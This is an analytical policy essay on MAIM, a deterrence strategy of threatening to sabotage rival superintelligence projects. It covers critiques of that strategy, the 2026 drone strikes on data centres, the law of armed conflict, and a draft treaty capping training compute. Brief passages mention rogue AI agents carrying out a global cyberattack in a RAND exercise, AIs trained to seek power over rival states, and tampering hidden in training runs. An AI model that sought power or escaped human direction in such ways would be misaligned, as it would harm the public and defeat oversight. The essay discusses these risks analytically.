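How much this matters depends on how quickly a recursion produces superintelligence. Suppose a rival needs two months to notice the recursion and another month to agree on a response. If the recursion takes a year, that leaves nine months for warnings, sabotage and negotiation, but if it takes three months, no time is left. Abecassis notes that some people think a recursion could be too fast to identify and respond to at all.

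By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. The "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave its authors' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research.

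These developments help Hendrycks and Khoja's case because governments will find it harder to dismiss recursion as speculation. But the developments also make recursion a worse red line, because a spy who finds thousands of AI agents running experiments at a leading laboratory may only be seeing routine work. Governments also have less time to agree on where the line should be. Hendrycks and Khoja could still be right that a full recursion would take months or years, since a speedup under human direction doesn't show how fast research would go without human direction.

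Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accept that the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits. MIRI does not object to force as such. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that the members of a treaty halting advanced AI should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Chips and buildings are easier to monitor than research, but companies have added a great deal of computing capacity since Abecassis wrote. Colossus 2 alone now has about seven times the capacity needed to train a model of Grok 4's size in three months. A limit that only stopped new construction would leave such sites running, and rivals would again have to find out what the owners were using them for.

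### What would a sabotaged state lose?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argues that even a threat of sabotage that everyone believed might not deter anyone. A government that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme. If it ignores the threat, it may lose the programme to an attack, but it has at least had a chance of succeeding.

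Suppose getting superintelligence first is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 5, and there is a 10% chance that sabotage will fail to stop it. Racing is then worth 10 minus 5, or 5, compared with zero for holding back. To deter the government, a successful attack would have to do more than about 5.6 of further damage. If sabotage failed half the time, that figure would rise to 90. So the less reliable sabotage is, the more destructive it has to be to deter a determined government.

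Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even if a government raced regardless, MAIM would do more than force it to spend money on protection. They argue that the government would learn from small attacks that worse ones might follow, and would be pushed toward less risky kinds of research. These are real benefits, but they amount to slowing a rival down, which falls short of deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja also don't believe a state would race at all costs if it expected such a response.

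They could have made the stronger argument that a government can give up recursion without giving up AI. Its companies can go on selling chatbots and coding tools, and they keep data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. Contrary to what Rehman and colleagues assume, the country would lose far more from an attack that wrecked those data centres than from obeying the red line. This argument works only for destructive attacks. The safest kinds of sabotage, such as hacking in to corrupt a training run, would deter the least, because the developers can restart from the last good copy of the model. Abecassis concludes that the threat would need to include wider attacks, perhaps on targets unrelated to AI, and these would be much more likely to lead to war.

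Tampering might do more lasting harm if it made the developers distrust their own model. IAPS suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military planning or weapons, the uses from which it would hope to gain a decisive advantage. A false claim would take China almost no effort, though American engineers might discover the bluff.

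### Unreliable and anonymous attacks

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do much more than delay a project. Engineers watch a model's performance closely during training and would probably notice interference long before the end. Chips would be harder to damage than centrifuges, because different organisations run different hardware in different places and could switch the power off once they noticed an attack. He says even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He has taken part in exercises in which players act as the governments in an AI race. In these exercises, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued, but more slowly. He had not seen cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development.

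These were only games, and he admits the sample is small. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a similar pattern in real wars, where few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even when countries with strong cyber forces launched them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that delay may be enough, since they want to gain some years and repeated delays could add up to that. Delay would not be enough near the end of a race. Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack. A saboteur who delayed the project by a month would then have to succeed again the next month, and after any failure might not get another chance.

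Wildeford and Delaney also argue that advanced AI could imitate another country's hackers so well that the victim couldn't tell who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage gives a state a reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out. That is true of the initial decision to race, but not of the escalation ladder, in which minor sabotage is meant to warn a government that it has gone too far. A government that blames its own engineers for a sabotaged training run gets no warning, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it.

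In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the things they most needed to know was who or what was responsible. Sabotage by a foreign government could cause the same confusion, and that government could blame rogue AI. But it can't send a clear message and stay anonymous with the same attack.

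Before attacking an American project, China would also have to believe that the United States would not respond with something worse. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same threat as evidence that vague red lines work, since no rival has taken down the American power grid. But if the threat has protected the grid, it might also protect American data centres, by deterring China from the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

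Both arguments work only if China thinks the United States would treat an attack on a data centre as much less serious than an attack on the grid. The American government could encourage that belief by saying so, as MAIM's communication measures would require, but if it wanted to win the race, it would have a strong reason to say the opposite.

Writers also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Training a large model is normal and legal, while firing missiles at a data centre is not, and Wildeford and Delaney expect leaders to be slow to see it differently. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this better describes the bid for dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid would be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials understand the stakes, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion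 may well change, but an attack before then would look like aggression to most of the world. Cyberattacks would require a smaller shift in opinion, because rival governments already carry them out.

### Hiding, hardening and spreading out

A government that takes the threat seriously can protect its project instead of holding back. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might do this by defending its data centres, concealing its progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination over red lines, and it would keep an American victory possible.

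Hendrycks and Khoja mainly answer that the cost and delay would leave such a country behind. This is convincing for underground data centres but less so for computer security, which developers have to improve anyway to keep out thieves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which the leading companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 in 2025. A company at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by a capable state. They thought level 5 was far off, but also expected large projects to use many AIs to find and fix flaws in their own software.

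If the companies succeed, rivals will no longer be able to stop a project quietly by hacking it and will have only missiles left. This could happen without any government breaking an agreement. IAPS comes to the awkward conclusion that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want the companies to reach level 5.

Weaker security also makes theft easier, but a reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that theft could itself be a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals. A smaller gap would make each side less afraid of being dominated by the other. But if people could not control the stolen model, two governments would then be running it instead of one.

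Developers could also spread their work over many smaller sites, and this gets easier as algorithms and chips improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM wouldn't stop those improvements, because they don't depend on a huge cluster in one place. Suppose the improvements cut the number of chips needed for a given model by two-thirds each year. A project that needs 160,000 chips today would need about 6,000 in three years and would be much easier to hide. If verification takes longer to develop than Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the threat of sabotage will weaken before verification is ready to replace it.

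Two researchers who co-wrote the original RAND commentary now want to protect AI projects from attack rather than rely on the threat of sabotage. Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's confidence that it could survive a first strike and retaliate. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States hides, disperses and defends its own AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to discourage an attack. The strategy, which aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down, also calls for developing defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

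These proposals would reassure the country that adopted them, but not necessarily its rivals. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither side faces a sudden defeat. If he is right, China has little to fear from a well-protected American project, and MAIM is mostly unnecessary. But if a recursion could produce a sudden leap, China would most fear a project it can neither see nor stop. Hiding data centres would also add to the misjudgements that Arnold describes. Mazarr says that neither government seems to expect a sudden leap now, but concedes that this could change.

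### A strike on the wrong target

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how these problems could combine. A country starts hiding its most advanced work and securing it against hackers. Its rival, still trying to enforce MAIM, becomes convinced that a particular data centre is training the most powerful model yet, and considers firing missiles at it. The rival could be wrong, and an attack could lead to nuclear war.

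They also point out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. With nuclear weapons, there was always a danger that somebody hadn't been told, and most officials know far less about superintelligence than their predecessors knew about the bomb. An American president who regarded AI as an ordinary industry would see a Chinese strike on a data centre as an unprovoked attack on the United States, even if China had meant it as a limited act of self-defence.

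Hendrycks and Khoja propose reducing this danger by having governments talk in advance and begin with minor sabotage. This would help if the attacker had months to try the milder options, but much less if it discovered a recursion late and thought it had only days, because it would be tempted to use whatever was most certain to work.

Despite all this, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence. They think it deserves particular attention if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is close. It might buy time for research on keeping AI under control, although governments in a standoff might also train their AIs to seek power over the other side. Both deterrence and a race to superintelligence would raise the risk of nuclear war, and they say they can't tell which would raise it more.

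### Does the danger come from the race?

Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar comparison, but with more confidence. They say that many complaints about MAIM are really about racing to superintelligence, because governments would misread each other's progress and consider attacking even if nobody had proposed MAIM. So they argue that the proposal should be compared not with peace but with an unmanaged race, in which governments might attack without warning.

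This reply answers most of Arnold's criticism. DeepSeek would have surprised American officials with or without a theory of deterrence, and frightened governments would be safer with agreed warnings. The reply also answers part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection, since a country could bomb the wrong data centre in any AI race.

Deterrence fails where MAIM's own measures, such as better cyber weapons and declared red lines, add to the danger. A leader who has announced a red line may feel bound to act on poor evidence to keep later threats credible. Rehman and colleagues warned that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

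The reply also assumes that governments are likely to attack AI projects anyway, and the evidence for this is thin. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on a board game about the AI race in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader. The game's developers say this has become more of a concern over time. By contrast, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees a great deal of hype about AI transforming deterrence, especially among people in the AI industry, and cites MAIM as an example.

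Delaney's IAPS review gives rough odds. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will use sabotage or attacks to delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will work as predicted.

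His figures also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. MAIM's warnings and agreed limits would be most valuable in that case, because they might contain the fighting. But the figures leave a 58% chance that China never sabotages American AI on that scale, and then persuading both governments to prepare for sabotage would mostly add a new risk.

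## What have the attacks on data centres in 2026 shown?

Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's in the autumn. Before then, anyone predicting the effects of such an attack had to rely on cyberattacks, war games and raids on nuclear sites. The strikes are good evidence of how badly drones can damage a data centre and how fast its owner can recover, but much weaker evidence about deterrence, because they all happened in wars that had already begun and no attacker was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

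### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Shaheds are cheap drones that explode on impact. Iran was responding to Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against it. An AWS site in Bahrain was also damaged, though it is less clear that Iran aimed at it. A doctoral candidate at Georgia Tech wrote that no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime before.

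According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), AWS confirmed that the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from the fire suppression systems had caused further damage. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Further Iranian attacks damaged AWS facilities in Bahrain in March and April, according to SMEX, a digital rights group. In September AWS said it could not restore access to the data and computing resources at two of its Gulf sites.

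Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses AWS, and runs Anthropic's model Claude on it for some intelligence tasks. But the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data in the country or on its military bases. Legal scholars writing in March knew of no special permission to move any of this data to Amazon's Gulf sites.

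Iran may have had other reasons. The Georgia Tech researcher suggests that it wanted to punish the UAE for its ties with the United States or unsettle the world economy, or that it hit whatever it could reach. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and the few that got through also struck airports and hotels. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that Iran could have had several of these aims at once.

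Both sides then hit more data centres. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck one in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. Iranian media published a list of sites run by Microsoft, Google and others, calling them "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" (The Intercept, 2026). On 2 April they claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centres on 23 September. The first attack cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reports that by 8 October, Russian strikes had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, some of them more than once. Russia's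 defence ministry claimed the sites were processing intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces.

Ukraine replied with five strikes in eleven days. Three were on Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine along with taxi, shopping, payment and cloud services. The dates below come from the Associated Press article *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

| Date | Site | Owner | Reported result |
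|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | Fire, and a complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules completely disabled |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Serious damage visible from space, no details from Yandex |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Services normal, according to the bank |
| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | No details from the company |

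Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but it lost three in four days. Payments, taxi rides and online orders failed, and some arbitration courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. Russia's digital sovereignty rules made this worse by requiring companies to store data inside the country. Ukraine had put critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage from Russian strikes.

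Yandex restored most of its key cloud services within days by moving them to other data centres. On 10 November it said it had restored 97.16% of the affected cloud customers' data and that the rest was permanently lost. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at about 100,000 terabytes, all of it belonging to customers with no backups on the platform. The newspaper Vedomosti reported that by 2 December Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files on its consumer storage service.

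The damaged sites held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, and full repairs to their buildings and equipment could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex also withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

### Did the strikes set back Russian AI?

Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models, and Vladimir housed the third. At first, experts thought all three were badly damaged. Four specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) said fans could have drawn in soot from the fires, because Yandex cools its servers with outside air. Soot conducts electricity, so it can short-circuit a server that the flames never reached. They expected cleaning to take months. Replacing ruined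 Nvidia chips could take years, since Western sanctions force Russian companies to buy them through intermediaries.

On 26 October Yandex said that none of the three machines had been damaged and that it had moved them all to new sites. Yandex has reason to play down its losses after losing three data centres, but the specialists were inferring damage they hadn't seen. The machines were not yet back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). If Yandex's account is accurate, the move set its AI work back by weeks or months rather than the years some experts predicted.

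Russia was already behind in AI, though estimates of the gap differ. Sberbank itself puts Russian models up to nine months behind the world's best, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, while the Associated Press says they are years behind. The size of Yandex's three machines supports the longer estimate. When Yandex announced them in 2021, they had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total, roughly as much computing power as 1,200 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 900 times as much. Training a model of Grok 4's size on all three Yandex machines would take more than 30 years.

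Sberbank's site at Balakovo might have mattered more in time. State media reported in 2024 that it would house Russia's biggest supercomputer, which Sberbank plans to start in 2027. The site gets its electricity from a nearby nuclear power station. Neither that station nor a hydroelectric plant in the area reported any damage, but an attack on an AI site could easily become an attack on its power supply.

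### When is a data centre a lawful target?

In their analysis of the AWS strikes, legal scholars at Just Security, a law and policy journal, stress that the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight, binds aggressor and victim alike. So the strikes on Yandex could be unlawful even though Russia invaded Ukraine, and the strikes on AWS could be lawful even if Iran had no right to attack the UAE.

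An attacker may aim only at **military objectives**. According to ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), a data centre qualifies only if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre that analyses drone footage to pick targets would probably meet this test, while a bank's servers normally would not.

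*Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that many data centres do both civilian and military work, and that a mixed site can be a legitimate target. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, went further during the Iran war, saying on television that any infrastructure used for moving military hardware is "absolutely a legitimate target". Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* calls this only partly correct, because an attack on a military objective must satisfy two more rules.

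**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Few people work in a data centre, so a strike on one may kill nobody. Yandex reported no injuries at Sasovo, whereas Ukrainian drones killed eight workers at two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries in July, according to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*.

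Most of the harm from losing a data centre happens elsewhere, which makes it hard to estimate. If an attacker can foresee that patients will die because a hospital loses its records, those deaths count in the legal assessment of the attack. Lawyers generally don't count inconvenience, such as a missed taxi. They disagree about whether destroying civilian data counts as damaging a civilian object, so it is unclear how much the data Yandex's customers lost would count.

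**Precaution** requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians. If Fars described the Bahrain attack accurately, Iran attacked the data centre before finding out what it was used for, when it should have checked first.

The Sasovo strike is harder to judge because Ukraine has not said whether it was aiming at the data centre or at the machine-tool plant that houses it, which supplies defence companies and is under Western sanctions. If the target was the plant, Ukraine had to include the damage to the data centre in its proportionality assessment. If the target was the data centre, Ukraine needed evidence that the site was helping the Russian armed forces, and training a commercial chatbot there would not normally be enough. The United States holds that armed forces may also attack industries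 that pay for a war, but most countries reject this view. Russia needed the same kind of evidence for every Ukrainian data centre it hit.

A peacetime attack under MAIM would first raise the separate question of whether the attacker had any legal right to use force. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. In 1981 the Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, and a strike on a data centre that might produce a dangerous model next year would be at least as hard to justify. Even in wartime, an attacker would struggle to show a "definite" advantage from destroying an unfinished model.

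### Drones, missiles and distance

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large AI projects are hard to protect, and the 2026 attacks support this for buildings. A drone with a fairly small explosive charge can do lasting damage. It doesn't have to hit the servers, because cooling units and generators usually stand outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Operators had prepared mainly for intruders, with fences and cameras.

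Air defences help, but they have to be nearly perfect. The UAE and Bahrain intercepted the vast majority of what Iran fired. If defenders shoot down 95% of incoming drones, an attacker that sends 40 at one data centre can still expect two to get through. Russia doesn't have enough air defence systems to cover such a large country. Some Russian commentators thought Sberbank had protected its site better than Yandex had, since the bank reported no disruption. After the strikes, Russia's digital ministry began talks with the armed forces about guarding data centres.

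Distance would protect American and Chinese sites better than it protected these. Iran is across the Gulf from the UAE, and Sasovo is several hundred kilometres from Ukraine, but Colossus 2, in Memphis, is roughly 10,000 kilometres from China. To hit it, China could use long-range missiles, which American officials might mistake for the start of a nuclear attack. It could also smuggle drones into the United States in advance, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it launched them from lorries inside Russia and destroyed several bombers. Neither method would be as easy to repeat as Ukraine's October strikes.

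### American AI sites abroad

Distance offers much less protection to American companies building in the Gulf. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. One of them, the Stargate campus planned for Abu Dhabi, would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Cheap energy, quick permits and Gulf investors' money attract developers, while some of their projects at home face long waits for grid connections and local bans on new data centres.

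Brookings identifies four risks for such sites. Spies or insiders could steal a model or tamper with it. The host government could use its own laws to demand data or change how the site operates. It could also gain leverage over the United States, because moving a data centre elsewhere is slow and expensive. The fourth risk is a physical attack. Companies can reinforce buildings, put them underground, jam drones or install air defences, but Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. Even a host that signs an agreement about data access can't guarantee that every missile will be stopped.

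Brookings wants governments to decide which work can safely go where, and doesn't conclude that companies should stay out of the Gulf. It has planned further papers on how to make these decisions. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, funds the project, and Google builds data centres. Brookings distinguishes between training a model and running it for customers. Customers get faster answers from a data centre near them, but training can happen almost anywhere, so there is a good case for keeping the largest training runs at home. That would not remove the risk of theft, because a company has to copy a model to the Gulf to run it there.

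An enemy can damage American AI by striking data centres overseas, without attacking the United States itself, as Iran did when it hit Amazon's buildings. If China disabled a training cluster in Abu Dhabi, an American president might hesitate to start a war over it. That makes the threat behind MAIM easier to believe, at least for projects that depend on such a site. But such a strike also draws in the host country, and UNIDIR warns that this can spread a war across borders. Brookings expects that the United States might have to promise to defend overseas clusters if they held too much of its computing.

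### Evidence about deterrence

Mutual vulnerability didn't restrain Russia or Ukraine. Russia attacked Ukraine's data centres even though its own were exposed, and Ukraine hit back 15 days later. However, they had already spent years attacking each other's power stations and refineries, so the risk of losing some data centres added little to what they already faced. Two governments at peace would have much more to lose from the first strike.

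Ukraine also showed that a country without nuclear weapons can bomb the data centres of one that has them without provoking a nuclear response. This is only weak evidence against the view that any physical attack would lead to nuclear war, because Russia had put up with Ukrainian strikes on more important targets and the Yandex machines had little strategic value. The United States might respond very differently if China destroyed New Carlisle. No attack in 2026 hit a frontier training site in a country that could retaliate against the attacker's own training sites.

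The cases are a better test of MAIM's practical requirements. MAIM relies on limited attacks as warnings, yet outsiders couldn't tell whether Ukraine had aimed the Sasovo strike at AI, a machine-tool factory or both. A government that meant an attack as a warning would have to say so publicly or through diplomats.

An attacker also has to know whether it has succeeded. Satellite images showed serious damage to Yandex's buildings, and for more than two weeks specialists believed that the supercomputers inside were probably ruined, until Yandex said they had survived. A government that feared superintelligence couldn't safely rely on that kind of evidence. It might end its attacks too early, or bomb the site again after it had already destroyed the project.

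MAIM's advice to build data centres far from cities would have done little for Yandex's customers. Sasovo is a small town, but people all over Russia lost services. A remote location protects users from outages only if the site is used solely to train models, or if other sites can take over its work.

Yandex recovered quickly because it had other data centres to use. Its three supercomputers were small and worked independently, so it could put them in separate places. A frontier developer could also move its chatbot to spare servers, but it would struggle to find another gigawatt of power and hundreds of thousands of chips for a training run. Six months of repairs would seriously set back a frontier project, given how fast rival sites are growing. AWS's loss of two sites suggests that some repairs could take longer.

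The operators' response to the attacks is a bad sign for MAIM. Ukrainian officials are moving equipment underground and abroad. Yandex has opened cloud facilities at secret locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. These precautions are sensible during a war, but if American and Chinese companies copied them in peacetime, the misjudgements Arnold fears would become more likely.

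## What would a treaty limiting compute contain?

Under a treaty limiting compute, governments would gather their AI chips at a limited number of declared sites and let foreign inspectors in. By contrast, Ukraine and Yandex began hiding their computing equipment after the strikes of 2026.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They work at MIRI, and Abecassis has also criticized MAIM. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. They say they aren't experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses. They thought neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

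An earlier draft treaty, from 2023, had the same main provision, a global ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. It also covered emergency plans, whistleblowers and a promise to avoid an arms race, but it left an enforcement agency to be created in later negotiations. Scher and colleagues set up the agency in their treaty and add detailed rules for chips and research. Under Daley's 2026 proposal, the United States and China would only declare their large training runs in advance.

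### Who would run it?

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. They could admit others, but Scher and colleagues want a small council that can act quickly. A Coalition Technical Body would register chips, review training runs and coordinate inspections. It could also change technical details, including the compute limits, unless the council vetoed the change.

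Other countries could join and suggest amendments, but only council members would vote on them. Countries that joined would also have to let the United States and China into their data centres. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and either could refuse. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments.

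This is very unequal, but the treaty would be close to useless if either power stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The NPT is also unequal, but it offers members help with civilian nuclear power. This treaty would instead let members buy AI chips, which non-members generally could not.

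### The limits on training

The draft has separate limits for new models and for further training of models that already exist.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Existing model, above 10²³ FLOP of further training | Prohibited |

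Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to show officials all its code and training data. The officials could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it began to show worrying abilities.

Existing models would have a separate limit because many already exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train as of mid-2025. Governments could not recall the many that developers had released openly, but could prevent large improvements to them. Inspectors would have to add up the compute used in successive runs on the same model, or a developer could split a large amount of training into small runs.

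Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They limit training compute instead, with a cap a little below what some strong models of 2025 used. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest models used far more, and Grok 4 exceeded the cap by a factor of 500. The treaty would therefore set the size of training runs back several years. Arms-control treaties have forced such reductions before, as when the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

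### How much could someone do with 16 chips?

A cap on training is useless if people can train models in secret, so the draft also limits how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites. The limit is the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Sixteen H100s running at half that speed would together perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,980 years, to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But they would reach the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

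Scher and colleagues give a figure of two years because they assume a less precise 8-bit format, in which the chips work about twice as fast as the table assumes. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic, so inspectors would be wise to plan for two years.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years | 1,980 years |
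| 100 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 231 days | 317 years |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 116 days |

With today's methods, someone with 16 hidden chips could do little harm to the treaty. Someone with 1,000 could break it in about three weeks, but still couldn't do a training run as large as Grok 4's.

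The quickest breakout would come from a known site. If all of Colossus 2's chips worked on one run at the same rate, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in half an hour and match Grok 4's training compute in about ten days. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose AI that is already safe, and because they are optimistic about inspections and enforcement.

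### Gathering the chips

Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory above the limit, move it to a declared site and register it. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could become declared sites if inspectors could secure and monitor them. Nobody could move AI chips without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

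Universities and small companies would have to register along with the big developers, because a single Nvidia rack with 72 chips is well above the limit. Owners couldn't avoid registering by dividing a cluster between buildings, since chips with a fast enough connection would count as one cluster wherever they are.

The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic by the drafters' own estimates. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by about day 100, but not to finish registering clusters of 16 until the second year. As an alternative, they suggest a staged timetable that starts with the largest sites. This would be more practical, but it would also give a dishonest government longer to hide chips.

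Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. The council could also limit annual production to prevent stockpiling. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would require the council's unanimous approval. Otherwise a country could join the treaty, build its own chip industry and then leave.

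Inspectors would also check what the declared chips were doing. If they couldn't tell whether an owner was obeying the rules, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### What would remain legal?

People could keep using existing models, including chatbots and coding tools. Researchers could develop AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body could also allow training runs above the cap for uses it judged safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

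Some of these exceptions would be hard to decide. In 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Under the treaty the company would have needed permission, and officials would have had to judge whether a model that helped design medicines could also help design a pathogen.

Research that makes AI more capable in general would face much tighter rules. The draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many sites, AI that doesn't rely on machine learning, and faster or more efficient chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban outright and which to allow under supervision. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

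### Better methods would overtake a fixed cap

A training cap set in FLOP becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. Today 16 chips need about four years to train a model at the cap. After one year they could train an equally capable model in 16 months, and after three years in less than eight weeks. To keep the training time at four years, governments would have to cut the number of chips allowed without monitoring to five after one year and to less than one after three, when inspectors would be looking for ordinary computers.

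Sometimes progress is faster still. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, which is roughly two years of normal progress. If a similar invention appeared under the treaty, officials might have no warning, and the technical body could lower the caps only after learning of it.

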